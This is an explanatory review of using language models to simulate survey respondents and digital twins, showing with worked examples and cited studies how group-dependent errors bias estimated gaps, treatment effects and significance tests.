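# Uneven accuracy in language-model simulations of people, and the bias it causes

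## How language models simulate people, and how their accuracy is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, to assign a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then turn most models into assistants such as ChatGPT through a second round of training, in which people rate the model's outputs and the developers adjust it towards the ones people preferred.

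Since the early 2020s, social scientists, pollsters and companies have also used these models as stand-ins for people. They describe a person to the model, add a survey question or the text of an experiment, and treat the output as a prediction of how such a person would answer. They do this mostly to save money. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a few minutes and some usage fees replacing months and thousands of dollars.

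The predictions are often better for some groups than for others, though. If a model is right about the young and wrong about the old, any comparison of young and old comes out wrong too. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a review of the field, use the word bias for exactly this, systematic inaccuracy about particular social groups. (Chatbots that give worse answers to some of their users are a separate problem: the people at issue here are the ones a model imitates, and they may never have typed a word to it.)

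### From a persona prompt to a group average

The researcher starts with a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to simulate. Anthis and colleagues give the example "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", and many prompts add education, party or region. The researcher then adds the survey question and its answer options, and counts the model's answer as one simulated participant's response. The researcher repeats this for many personas, or many times for the same persona because the model picks its words partly at random, and then averages the answers by group. In an experiment, two groups of simulated participants get different versions of the text, and the difference between their average answers is the simulated treatment effect.

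Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, used a very simple persona prompt that gave only a country, an age group and a date (late 2022). Three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered three questions about how often the person lacks companionship, feels left out or feels isolated. The answers were added up to give a score from 3 to 9. Each simulated participant got a new conversation, and the team scheduled 50 draws for each combination of model, country, prompt type and wording. The human benchmark, the real people's answers used for comparison, came from a 2022 EU survey.

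Researchers can get answers from a model in more than one way. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) read the probabilities the model assigned to options A, B, C and so on, rather than having it write an answer, and treated them as the distribution of opinion. Some newer commercial models do not provide these probabilities in usable form, as da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Terra in *Population Fidelity*. Researchers can instead collect written answers one by one, or ask the model what percentage of people would pick each option.

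Chen and colleagues tried both alternatives on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. They measured the distance between simulated and human answer distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Three of their four models scored between 0.27 and 0.38 with one answer per person, and below 0.05 with percentages. The fourth mostly failed to return valid percentages. So some of the error that seems to come from a model's lack of information about a population comes from how the researcher asked.

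A persona prompt with seven traits produces the same simulated answer, apart from chance variation, for any two people who share those traits, however different they are otherwise. A digital twin is meant to capture more of the individual. Its prompt contains a long record of one real person's earlier answers, or an interview transcript, and the model predicts that person's next answer. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a large open collection of such records. Over four waves in early 2025, 2,058 Americans spent an average of almost two and a half hours answering 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and many other topics. The team held back 88 questions for testing and wrote the others into prompts. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) later used the whole record, in prompts of about 128,000 characters each.

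### Five people and five measures

In an invented example, five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and three simulations predict their answers. The flat simulation predicts a 4 for everyone. The shifted simulation predicts one point above each person's actual answer. The shuffled simulation produces the right set of answers but assigns most of them to the wrong people.

| | Human | Flat | Shifted | Shuffled |
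|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Eve | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **Mean** | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Error in the group mean** | | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **Individual accuracy** | | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| **Correlation across people** | | none | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| **Ratio of spreads** | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The signed error is the simulated answer minus the human answer. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) defines it the same way. In the flat simulation, Ana's signed error is +2 and Dev's is −1. The average of the signed errors is the error in the group mean, so positive and negative errors cancel.

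Individual accuracy ignores the signs. Peng and colleagues compute it as

individual accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale).

The range here is 7 − 1 = 6. The flat simulation is off by 2, 0, 0, 1 and 1 points, an average of 0.8, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.8/6, or about 0.87.

Correlation across people runs from −1 to 1. It is high when people who gave higher answers also get higher simulated answers, even if the simulated answers are too high or too low overall. Correlation is undefined for the flat simulation, because both the human and the simulated answers have to vary. The ratio of spreads is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means that the simulated people differ from each other less than the real people do.

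The flat simulation has the highest individual accuracy and the correct mean, although it contains no information about any particular person. A company that wants to find its least satisfied customers would do far better with the shifted simulation, which ranks all five people correctly even though its mean is off by a full point. The shuffled simulation matches the true mean and spread exactly, but it would identify Eve as the least satisfied customer instead of Ana.

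In the study by Peng and colleagues, replacing a demographic persona with a full digital twin raised the correlation for one question, about feeling a lack of control, from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised individual accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A model can also score well on one measure of accuracy while getting groups wrong. Da Silva and colleagues construct three imaginary models whose pooled answers match a survey exactly and whose accuracy is nearly identical. One gives every group the same answers, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third has differences of the right size between the wrong groups. Li and colleagues found a real case in France, where younger adults averaged 5.05 on the loneliness scale and older adults 4.06. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash put these averages at 4.34 and 3.40. Both are about 0.7 too low, but the difference between them (older minus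 younger) is nearly right, at −0.93 in the simulation and −1.00 in the real data. The simulation would therefore mislead someone about how lonely French people are, but not about the age difference.

Comparing scores from different studies can mislead for two reasons. First, some researchers calculate a correlation across the questions that one person answered, while others calculate it across people. A high correlation is much easier to achieve across questions. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "I love my family" than with "I enjoy being insulted", so a model that predicts the typical person's answers for everyone scores well on each individual without distinguishing between them. Second, studies define accuracy differently. Under the formula above, predicting a 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83, while Chen and colleagues count only exact matches and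 would score it 0.

### What a score needs beside it

An individual accuracy of 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers from 1 to 7 would average about 0.69 on the same five people. The shuffled simulation also scores higher than random answers, even though its correlation is negative. Across the outcomes in Peng and colleagues' study, random answers scored 0.629, compared with 0.748 for the digital twins.

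A tougher comparison is a prediction that gives everyone the survey average, as the flat simulation does. It can score well even though it treats all groups alike. Language models can also score well while getting the pattern of group differences wrong. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, da Silva and colleagues found a median accuracy of about 0.83. They also scored, from 0 to 1, whether the same groups resembled each other in the simulation as in the survey, and the median was only about 0.06. Chen and colleagues compared models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On ten attitude questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the table got 58.9 percent of individuals exactly right, and the best of four models only tied with it. On the World Values Survey, the table got 38.8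 percent right, while the models got between 17 and 25 percent when they gave single answers.

These comparisons put the models at a slight disadvantage, because both the average and the lookup table require human answers to the same question. A pollster who already has those answers has less reason to simulate them. The comparisons still show what an accuracy score can prove. If a model only matches the survey average, it may have learned where the middle of public opinion lies, but its score is not evidence that it can distinguish between groups.

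There is also a ceiling, because people do not fully agree with themselves. Toubia and colleagues put their 88 test questions to the same participants again at least two weeks later, and the second answers matched the first with an accuracy of 81.72 percent. Many researchers therefore divide a model's score by this retest score. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024)

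In a study of digital twins that draw on interviews, a raw accuracy of 0.33 on one question about public spending becomes 0.45 after it is divided by people's agreement with their own earlier answers. The adjustment is reasonable, but it also raises the baseline. If the five invented people agreed with their own earlier answers at a rate of 0.90, the flat simulation would reach 96 percent of the human ceiling.

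The human data used as a benchmark can also contain errors. Li and colleagues compared their models with two samples from the same EU survey, one from randomly recruited panels and one from volunteer online panels. The French age gap in loneliness was −1.00 in the random sample and −0.52 in the volunteer sample. A model's measured error on that gap therefore depends a good deal on which sample the researcher uses as the benchmark.

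### Training data, cutoffs and leakage

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developers added nothing to its training data. Leakage occurs when that data contains a test question, an experiment or its results. A model trained on a famous study's findings can reproduce them even if it is bad at predicting people, and its score then overstates how well it would do on a new study. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the absence of leakage as a condition for extending a test result to questions outside the test.

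Many of the held-back questions in *Twin-2K-500* come from classic experiments of the 1970s and 1980s, which textbooks have retold ever since. This may explain a result from Peng and colleagues, whose digital twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a well-known version of the experiment but none in a new version. They say the difference is probably due to leakage. They are right to be cautious, because the two versions also differ in ways other than how well known they are.

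Researchers would have to search a model's training data to measure how close a test is to it. But the developers of the largest commercial models, which tend to imitate people best, typically publish only the data's cutoff date. Hullman and colleagues say researchers can instead train their own model, use one with open training data, or study only material that appeared after the cutoff. They add that researchers still rarely check for overlap. Of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only one compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions of the same results.

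Most researchers instead infer how close a study is to the training data from its publication date or topic. Neither is strong evidence. A survey conducted after the model's training cutoff cannot be in the training data, but the same question and its answers may have appeared in every earlier wave. A study from before the cutoff may or may not be in the data. Calling a topic "well covered online" is usually a guess about the training data, seldom based on a count.

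### The first studies

Optimism about simulating people with language models goes back to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, short life stories based on real participants in American political surveys. According to Li and colleagues, the simulated answers reproduced the distributions of real answers within subgroups and the links between people's traits, attitudes and reported behaviour.

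Santurkar and colleagues reached a less encouraging result in the same year. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 Pew Research Center questions and compared the answers with the opinions of 60 American demographic groups. They first asked the questions without a persona to get each model's default answers, the ones it tends to give when it knows little about the person. In every model, these answers were a poor match for the opinions of several groups, including people aged 65 or older, widowed people and Mormons. The team then added persona prompts for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group in the prompt, but the improvement was similar for nearly all groups, and the disparities remained. As Li and colleagues point out, this second test did not include age. The often-repeated finding about older people therefore applies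 to default answers and doesn't show how well a model simulates a 70-year-old when asked to.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT full personas that included age, race and party, and compared its answers with those in the American National Election Study. The averages were close, but ChatGPT's answers varied too little, and the links between traits and opinions were often wrong. Forty-eight percent of the regression coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

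All of these models are now several generations old. Tests from 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results. They use newer models and longer descriptions of each person, and some include questions from after the training cutoff.

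## When uneven accuracy biases a comparison

Many of these tests report how accurate a model is for each group, but the people who run simulations usually want a comparison, such as how much more the young support a policy than the old do, or how far a message changes people's minds. Accuracy scores for each group are a poor guide to such comparisons, because the error in a comparison depends on the average signed error within each group. A model can be far less accurate for one group and still get the gap between the groups right, or be equally accurate for both and get the gap badly wrong.

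### The error in a group gap

Take two groups, and let Z be 1 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0. Y is a person's real answer and e is the signed error, so the simulated answer is Y + e. Within each group, the average simulated answer is then the average real answer plus the average signed error. Subtracting group 0 from group 1 gives

simulated gap = true gap + (mean of e in group 1 − mean of e in group 0).

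The part in brackets is the whole error in the group gap. Statisticians often write it as Cov(Z, e) ÷ Var(Z), the covariance of group membership with the error, divided by the variance of group membership. This is the same number. If p is the share of people in group 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the two mean errors, then

Cov(Z, e) = p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

Var(Z) is p(1 − p), so the division leaves m₁ − m₀.

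Suppose 60 percent of group 1 and 40 percent of group 0 support a policy, but a simulation estimates 55 and 45 percent. The signed errors are −5 and +5, so the error in the gap is −5 − 5 = −10 points, and a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 10. If the groups are equally large, the simulation still gives the correct overall support of 50 percent, so checking only the national figure would not reveal the problem. Checking accuracy by group would not reveal it either, because the estimates are off by five points for both. If group 1 made up 70 percent of the population, the simulation would estimate overall support at 52 percent instead of 54, an error of only two points, but the gap would still be half its true size.

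Hullman and colleagues work through the same case in symbols, for a study of how donations differ by political affiliation. Their model overestimates donations by δ/2 for one side and underestimates them by δ/2 for the other. The errors average to zero over everyone, but the estimated difference between the sides is off by δ.

Most researchers compare more than two groups, and the formula extends to those comparisons. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) consider a regression with several traits in *Large Language Models*, a framework for economists who use model output as data. If a researcher regresses simulated answers on age, education and party together, the error in each coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the signed errors on the same three traits. So the age coefficient is correct only if the errors are unrelated to age among people with the same education and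 party. Economists have known this result since the 1990s, when they worried about people misreporting in surveys.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

So a simulated gap is unbiased exactly when the mean signed error is the same in both groups, even if that error isn't zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash came close on the French age gap in loneliness because its mean errors for the two age groups were similar. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives a stricter condition, that errors average zero for every combination of traits. Researchers need this to trust the levels as well as the gaps.

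Random noise that averages zero does not bias a difference in means, even if one group gets much more of it. Suppose the real answers have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 for group 1 and 1.5 for group 0. The noise is unrelated to the answers and averages zero in each group. Individual accuracy is then much worse in group 0, but the simulated gap is right on average, and more draws make it more precise.

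Uneven accuracy does bias other statistics. The simulated standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25), or 1.12, in group 1 and √(1 + 2.25), or 1.80, in group 0, so group 0 looks far more divided even though the two groups are equally divided. Correlations shrink by the same factors. If the true correlation between income and the answers is 0.50 in both groups, the simulated correlation is 0.45 in group 1 and 0.28 in group 0, and a researcher might conclude that income matters less in group 0.

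Language models more often produce too little spread than too much, which can inflate standardized effects (differences divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure in psychology). For example, if the true gap is 0.5 points and the true standard deviation is 1, a simulation that gets the gap exactly right but has a standard deviation of 0.6 raises the standardized effect from 0.50 to 0.83.

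Random errors also don't always average zero. If someone's real answer is 7 on a seven-point scale, the model can only be right or too low. Random errors near the ends of a scale therefore shift the average towards the middle, and the shift is larger in the group with more errors.

### Yes-or-no questions

Every answer to a yes-or-no question lies at an end of the scale, so unequal accuracy usually biases the gap between groups. Suppose 30 percent of each group would really say yes. The model correctly predicts the answers of 90 percent of people in group 1 and 70 percent in group 0, and within each group it is equally accurate for yeses and noes. Out of 100 people in group 1, it correctly predicts 27 of the 30 yeses and wrongly predicts yes for 7 of the 70 noes, for a total of 34 yeses. Out of 100 people in group 0, it correctly predicts 21 yeses and wrongly predicts another 21, for a total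 of 42. The simulation therefore shows a gap of 8 percentage points between two groups that would really say yes at the same rate.

In general, if p is the true share of yeses and a is the accuracy, the simulated share is

a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p).

This equals p only if the model is always right or the true share is 50 percent. The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate for people who would say yes and people who would say no. If its accuracy differs between them, the errors can cancel out. For example, if the model turned 15 of the 30 yeses in group 0 into noes and 15 of the 70 noes into yeses, it would be only 70 percent accurate, but its estimate would be the correct 30 percent. But there is no particular reason to expect the errors to balance this way.

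Equal accuracy in the two groups doesn't guarantee a correct gap either. An accuracy of a in both groups multiplies any true gap by 2a − 1, so at 85 percent accuracy a 10-point gap shrinks to 7. Medical researchers know this pattern well. The *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, which the EU's food-safety agency (EFSA) wrote for its assessors, says that mistakes equally likely in both groups usually make a real effect look smaller.

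Yang and Wang compare the two kinds of error. They generated an artificial dataset of 10,000 patients, half of whom took a new drug, and set the drug's true effect on the risk of a bad reaction at 1.0 (in log-odds, the unit of their regression). They had three imaginary AI systems label who had a reaction.

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of all labels flipped at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
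| Missed 25% of reactions among drug takers, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Missed 3% of reactions among drug takers, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labels biased the comparison less than the set with 93.6 percent accuracy, and slightly less than the set with 93.8 percent. Those two sets are almost equally accurate, yet one makes the drug look safe and the other makes it look dangerous. Yang and Wang chose the error rates for illustration, so their example shows that high accuracy doesn't rule out this bias, but not how often real models err this way.

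### A pull towards a default answer

Errors that depend on the group can arise without any fault that is specific to the group, simply because a model has a default answer. Suppose the default is 50 percent support, and the model mixes it with the group's true support:

simulated support = (1 − w) × true support + w × 50.

The weight w is 0.1 for a group the model has a lot of information about and 0.5 for a group it has little about. This difference in weights can affect the gap in several ways.

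| True support (w = 0.1 / w = 0.5) | Simulated support | True gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 68 / 40 | 40 | 28 |
| 70 / 70 | 68 / 60 | 0 | 8 |
| 66 / 75 | 64.4 / 62.5 | −9 | 1.9 |
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 |

A real difference of 40 points shrinks by almost a third. Where the groups agree, the simulation shows a false difference of 8 points. In the third row, the group with less support appears to have more. The last row has no error because both groups happen to be at the default.

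The random mistakes on yes-or-no questions follow the same arithmetic. Being right 90 percent of the time is equivalent to putting a weight of 0.2 on a default of 50 percent, and being right 70 percent of the time is equivalent to a weight of 0.6.

So the bias depends on both the question and the group. If the default were 70 percent, the second row would show no error, and a researcher who tested the model on that question would conclude that it simulates both groups perfectly. On another question, with true support of 30 percent in both groups, the model would produce a false gap of 16 points. Predicting one or two gaps well is therefore weak evidence that the model will predict others well. A better test uses questions on which the group's true answers are far from the default, some above it and some below.

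### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Accuracy can differ between questions in the same way. Suppose a model's estimates are off by 2 points on average for questions that resemble its training data and by 8 points for questions that don't. A researcher tests it on a set of questions of which 80 percent are familiar and finds an average error of

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 points.

The researcher then uses the model for a project in which only 20 percent of the questions are familiar. The average error there is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 points, more than twice the advertised figure. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ because the mix of questions changed.

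The mix is likely to change in this direction. Researchers need human answers to test a model, and the easiest to get come from published surveys and well-known experiments. But people most want simulations for questions nobody has asked yet.

Uneven accuracy can create a false trend in comparisons over time. If a model overstates support by 2 points for years that its training data covers and by 8 points for later years, simulated support rises by 6 points even when the population's opinion hasn't changed. The formula for groups applies here, with Z marking the later period.

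According to Ludwig and colleagues, a test score is misleading if the model does better on material in its training data and the researcher's sample is more likely to be in that data than the material the conclusion is about. The researcher can avoid this by listing all the questions of interest and drawing the test questions at random. About 20 percent of the test questions will then be familiar, as in the full list, and the test will show an error of about 6.8 points. This estimate is sound even if the model has memorized some of the questions.

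According to Hullman and colleagues, Manning and Horton (2025) followed this route. They defined a finite set of scenarios and drew a random sample from it. They used one part of the sample to find the prompts that best predicted human behaviour and the other to test those prompts. The result holds for the scenarios in that set. Researchers could still learn little from a random sample of published experiments about experiments that no one has designed.

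Telling the model to ignore text it was trained on does not solve the problem. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the first half of the official descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to disregard everything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330. The model also correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House more than 91 percent of the time, but always predicting failure would have been right 92.6 percent of the time, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed.

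### Comparisons between treatments

In an experiment that compares people who saw one text with people who saw another, Z marks the treatment. The error in the simulated treatment effect is the mean signed error under treatment minus the mean signed error under control. A digital twin whose answers are always one point too high does not bias the estimated effect, because the extra point appears in both conditions and cancels out.

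According to Perkowski (2025), whose analysis Hullman and colleagues summarize, anyone who experiments on digital twins has to defend the assumption that the error from the prompt is the same in both conditions. If this error also interacts with the errors for particular people, so that changing the prompt distorts some twins more than others, those distortions must also average out to zero.

The assumption can fail in a way that has no parallel in experiments on people. A real participant's income, mood and local supermarket are set before the experiment begins, so they don't depend on which version of the text the participant gets. A simulated participant has only what the prompt contains, and the model fills in the rest. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) shows the consequence with simulated demand for 40 products at different prices. Changing the price in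 the prompt also changed unspecified details that should have stayed constant. For example, if a higher price makes the model write as though the shopper were richer, the simulation compares poorer shoppers at a low price with richer ones at a high price, and demand looks less sensitive to price than it is.

Researchers often want to know whether a treatment works better for one group than for another. Four mean errors then enter, one for each group in each condition:

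error = (treated − control, group 1) − (treated − control, group 0).

Suppose a model overstates young people's support by 4 points with or without a persuasive message, and understates old people's support by 6 points without the message and by 1 point with it. Its estimate of the message's effect is correct for the young but 5 points too high for the old, so the comparison of the two effects is also off by 5 points. If the model had understated old people's support by 6 points in both conditions, it would still have been less accurate for the old than for the young, but both effects would have been correct. A model's accuracy on a group's opinions therefore doesn't show whether it will predict the group's reactions correctly.

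### The conditions for replacing people outright

Ludwig and colleagues ask when a researcher may substitute a model's output for a human measurement without correction. They treat the model as a black box and apply the same reasoning to simulated participants as to models that label news or legislation. They arrive at two conditions, which Hullman and colleagues adopt as the standard for simulated studies.

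Simulated answers can replace human ones without biasing an estimate if two conditions hold. The first is that there is no leakage, or that the sampling plan makes it harmless. The second is that the equations defining the quantity of interest still hold with simulated answers. A mean, for instance, is the number μ for which the differences between the answers and μ average zero. If the simulated answers are 2 points too high on average, the solution is also 2 points too high. Treatment effects and regression coefficients have similar equations. To estimate the averages of two groups, the simulated answers need a mean signed error of zero in each group. To estimate only the gap between the averages, the mean signed errors just need to be equal.

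Meeting the leakage condition does not ensure that the other condition is met, because a model that was never trained on a survey can still make errors that correlate with age or party.

Ludwig and colleagues show that a limit on the size of a model's errors also limits the distortion of the equations, but within that limit the errors can still fall in the most harmful pattern. For example, if each group average is off by up to 3 points, the gap between two groups can be off by as much as 6, and many real gaps are smaller than that. Ludwig and colleagues also prove that a model is safe for every possible analysis only if it reproduces the human measurement exactly. A pollster who cares about only one gap needs less than this, because equal mean errors in the two groups are enough, but it is hard to know that they are equal without asking people.

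Hullman and colleagues report a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which labels with 90 percent accuracy were used in a regression as if they were human ones. The resulting estimate had a bias of roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time, instead of 95 percent.

The intervals fail because the usual formula for them accounts only for chance variation. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, coverage of 40 percent means that the bias is about 2.2 standard errors. Four times as much data would halve the standard error without reducing the bias, so the narrower intervals would contain the truth less than 1 percent of the time.

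The pattern of errors also changes with the model and the prompt. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label the same financial headlines as good or bad news, with nine prompts each, and related the labels to later stock returns. The estimated relationship varied in size and sometimes in sign. Because the headlines and returns were the same every time, the differences came from the labels, and the estimates cannot all be right. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) warn that the choice of model or prompt can produce false findings and hide real effects.

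### Why a good match elsewhere is not enough

Researchers seldom try to show that these conditions hold. More often they show that a model's answers resemble human answers in some studies and then use the model, or invite others to use it, in related ones. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. The evidence may be that effects point the same way as in the human study, that effect sizes correlate, that human judges fail to tell simulated answers from real ones, or that experts find the answers plausible. Some researchers also ask the model for its reasons and find them convincing.

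Hullman and colleagues object that none of this evidence bears on whether a model's errors bias a comparison. A judge who can't tell a simulated answer from a real one still doesn't know whether the errors are larger for Republicans, or point the other way. The studies whose results the simulations match may also be the ones closest to the training data. And people tend to wrongly assume that a model that does well on one task will do well on related ones, as a person would. Someone who can define metaphor can usually spot one in a text, while models often define it correctly but fail to spot examples.

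Yang and Wang had eight models rescore essays that first- and second-graders had written in a randomized trial of a reading programme. Based on the original human scores, the programme's effect on the social studies essays was 0.44. All eight models found a positive effect, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, but yielded a rather modest effect. Gemma-3-27B came closest to the human estimate, with a correlation of only 0.65, so the model that agreed best with the human graders was not the best one for estimating the effect. Grading essays is a different task from imitating pupils, but the formula for the error is the same.

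The objection is strongest against broad claims, such as that a model which behaves like people in a few trust games can be used to study human trust in general. It is weaker when the model has already matched people on the same comparison. If a model's error on the gap between old and young has stayed within a point over twenty earlier questions on pensions, there is some reason to expect a similar error on the twenty-first. Pollsters often make a similar assumption when they reuse weights from an earlier election. The assumption can still fail, and supporting it requires signed errors by group, which few validation studies report. Hullman and colleagues accept looser evidence for exploratory work that is followed by a human study. For firm conclusions, they want calibration, which uses a sample of human answers to remove the error.

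### Small effects

Many effects that social scientists study are small. Hullman and colleagues give a typical range of correlations from 0.1 to 0.35. Between two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.1 is a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale whose answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is 0.3 points. Errors of +0.15 in one group and −0.15 in the other can erase such a gap or double it. Each error is 2.5 percent of the scale's range and would hardly show in an accuracy score.

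In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post on the same work, Jessica Hullman argues that such errors are quite likely. They arise whenever a model is more accurate for some types of participants, or for scenarios closer to its training data.

Simulated participants are cheap to add, which makes this problem worse. Suppose two groups are each split 50–50 on a question, but a model's errors create a false gap of 2 percentage points between them. The more participants researchers simulate, the more likely the gap is to be statistically significant on a standard test.

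| Simulated participants per group | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 points | 10% |
| 2,000 | 1.6 points | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 81% |
| 50,000 | 0.3 points | nearly 100% |

Without the bias, the chance would be 5 percent in every row. Few researchers would ever pay to survey 10,000 people per group, but simulating that many takes an afternoon. According to EFSA's guidance, a larger study reduces random error, but systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large one.

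This matters for the proposal to use simulations only as a filter, to find promising ideas that researchers then test on people. If 10 of 100 ideas are right, and each simulation has a bias of 2 points and 10,000 simulated participants per group, about 73 of the 90 wrong ideas would pass. Even if all 10 right ideas passed too, nearly nine in ten of the ideas that passed would be wrong. Requiring a larger gap, for example 5 points, would let fewer wrong ideas through, but it would also discard every real effect smaller than that.

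Others suggest trusting only the ranking, for example which of twenty messages persuades best. This removes any error the messages share, but not errors that differ between messages. When the true effects are close, small differences in error are enough to change the order.

Hullman and colleagues cite little evidence on this point, but it fits the arithmetic. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues (2024), covering bargaining, auctions and similar situations, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right. The two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.

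## Digital twins of Americans in nineteen studies

Digital twins should make fewer of these errors than short persona prompts, because their prompts contain hundreds of a real person's answers. Peng and colleagues ran a large test of this, published in *Science Advances* in September 2026. Between April and June 2025, they invited the people who had answered the questions in *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset by Toubia and colleagues, to 19 new online studies. Of these, 1,784 people took part, each in seven or eight studies on average.

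The team's 23 researchers designed the studies around their own interests, including hiring algorithms, hotel fees, luxury sweaters, fake news and political donations. They preregistered the studies by filing their plans and a list of 164 outcomes in advance. They also preregistered the correlation between twins and people as a measure of success. They added individual accuracy, the comparisons with simpler prompts and the whole analysis of demographic groups later, so those results are exploratory.

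### How each twin is matched with its person

Each twin's prompt starts with the person's earlier answers: 14 on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive abilities, 34 on economic preferences, 48 from classic experiments on biased thinking and 40 on whether the person would buy a product at a given price. The new survey follows as text, without the person's answers. If the person had been randomly assigned to the treatment group of an experiment, the twin got the treatment version too. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, then filled in the survey.

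Every simulated answer therefore has a human partner, and the data contain a signed error for each person on each outcome.

### Overall results

To find out how much the long record contributes, the team also ran the surveys both with only the 14 demographic answers in the prompt and with no personal information.

| Basis of the prediction | Individual accuracy | Average correlation across people |
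|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model without personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means that the twin's answers are off by 1.5 points on average. Using the full record instead of demographics alone reduces that error by about a hundredth of a point, which is not statistically significant. It also raises the correlation by more than a third, to 0.197, so the twins rank people better, though their answers are hardly closer to the real ones. The correlation is still weak, and Peng and colleagues liken it to the one between height and intelligence.

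The averages were not very accurate either. Even with the full record, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The team estimated that an average from just ten people would be about as accurate. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

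Errors can cancel between questions as well as between people. In the study on fees, people rated how fair 19 charges were on a seven-point scale. Their overall average was 3.28 and the twins' was 3.27. But Peng and colleagues' results for individual charges show that the twins rated ticket delivery fees about one point too fair and toll transponder fees 0.9 points too unfair.

In a retest by Toubia and colleagues, people reproduced their earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.817. The twins would reach 92 percent of that figure, but random answers would reach 77 percent. The retest covered older tasks, so it does not show how consistently people would answer the new ones.

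The twins' predictions are weak partly because these outcomes are hard for any method to predict. For the 106 outcomes with more than 650 participants, the team trained XGBoost, a standard statistical program, on people's full records and their real answers to the question being predicted. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Even when trained on 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed data from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins needed no answers to the new question, which is an advantage for someone who only wants to rank customers roughly.

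The team also tried GPT-5, a DeepSeek model, two Gemini models and a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the dataset, but none significantly outperformed the original GPT-4.1. Turning off the randomness in GPT-4.1's word choice gave the best results, with a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. These models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Whose twins are more accurate

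To look for differences between groups, the team averaged each participant's accuracy over all the outcomes they answered. The team then turned the 14 demographic questions into 61 yes-or-no variables, such as having a postgraduate degree, and trained XGBoost to predict a person's accuracy from these variables.

They then drew a partial dependence plot for each trait. For education, the program changes every participant's education to "high school graduate", leaves their other traits unchanged and averages the predicted accuracies. It repeats this for every other level of education, and the averages form a curve. A flat curve means that education makes no difference to the predictions.

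Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and for those with higher incomes. It also tended to be higher for political moderates than for people who were very liberal or very conservative, and for people who attended religious services moderately often.

The article's text gives only the direction of these differences, and their size appears only in its plots. Using the full record adds only 0.014 to the accuracy of a prompt with no personal information. A gap of 0.02 between two groups would be larger than that gain, but would equal only 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

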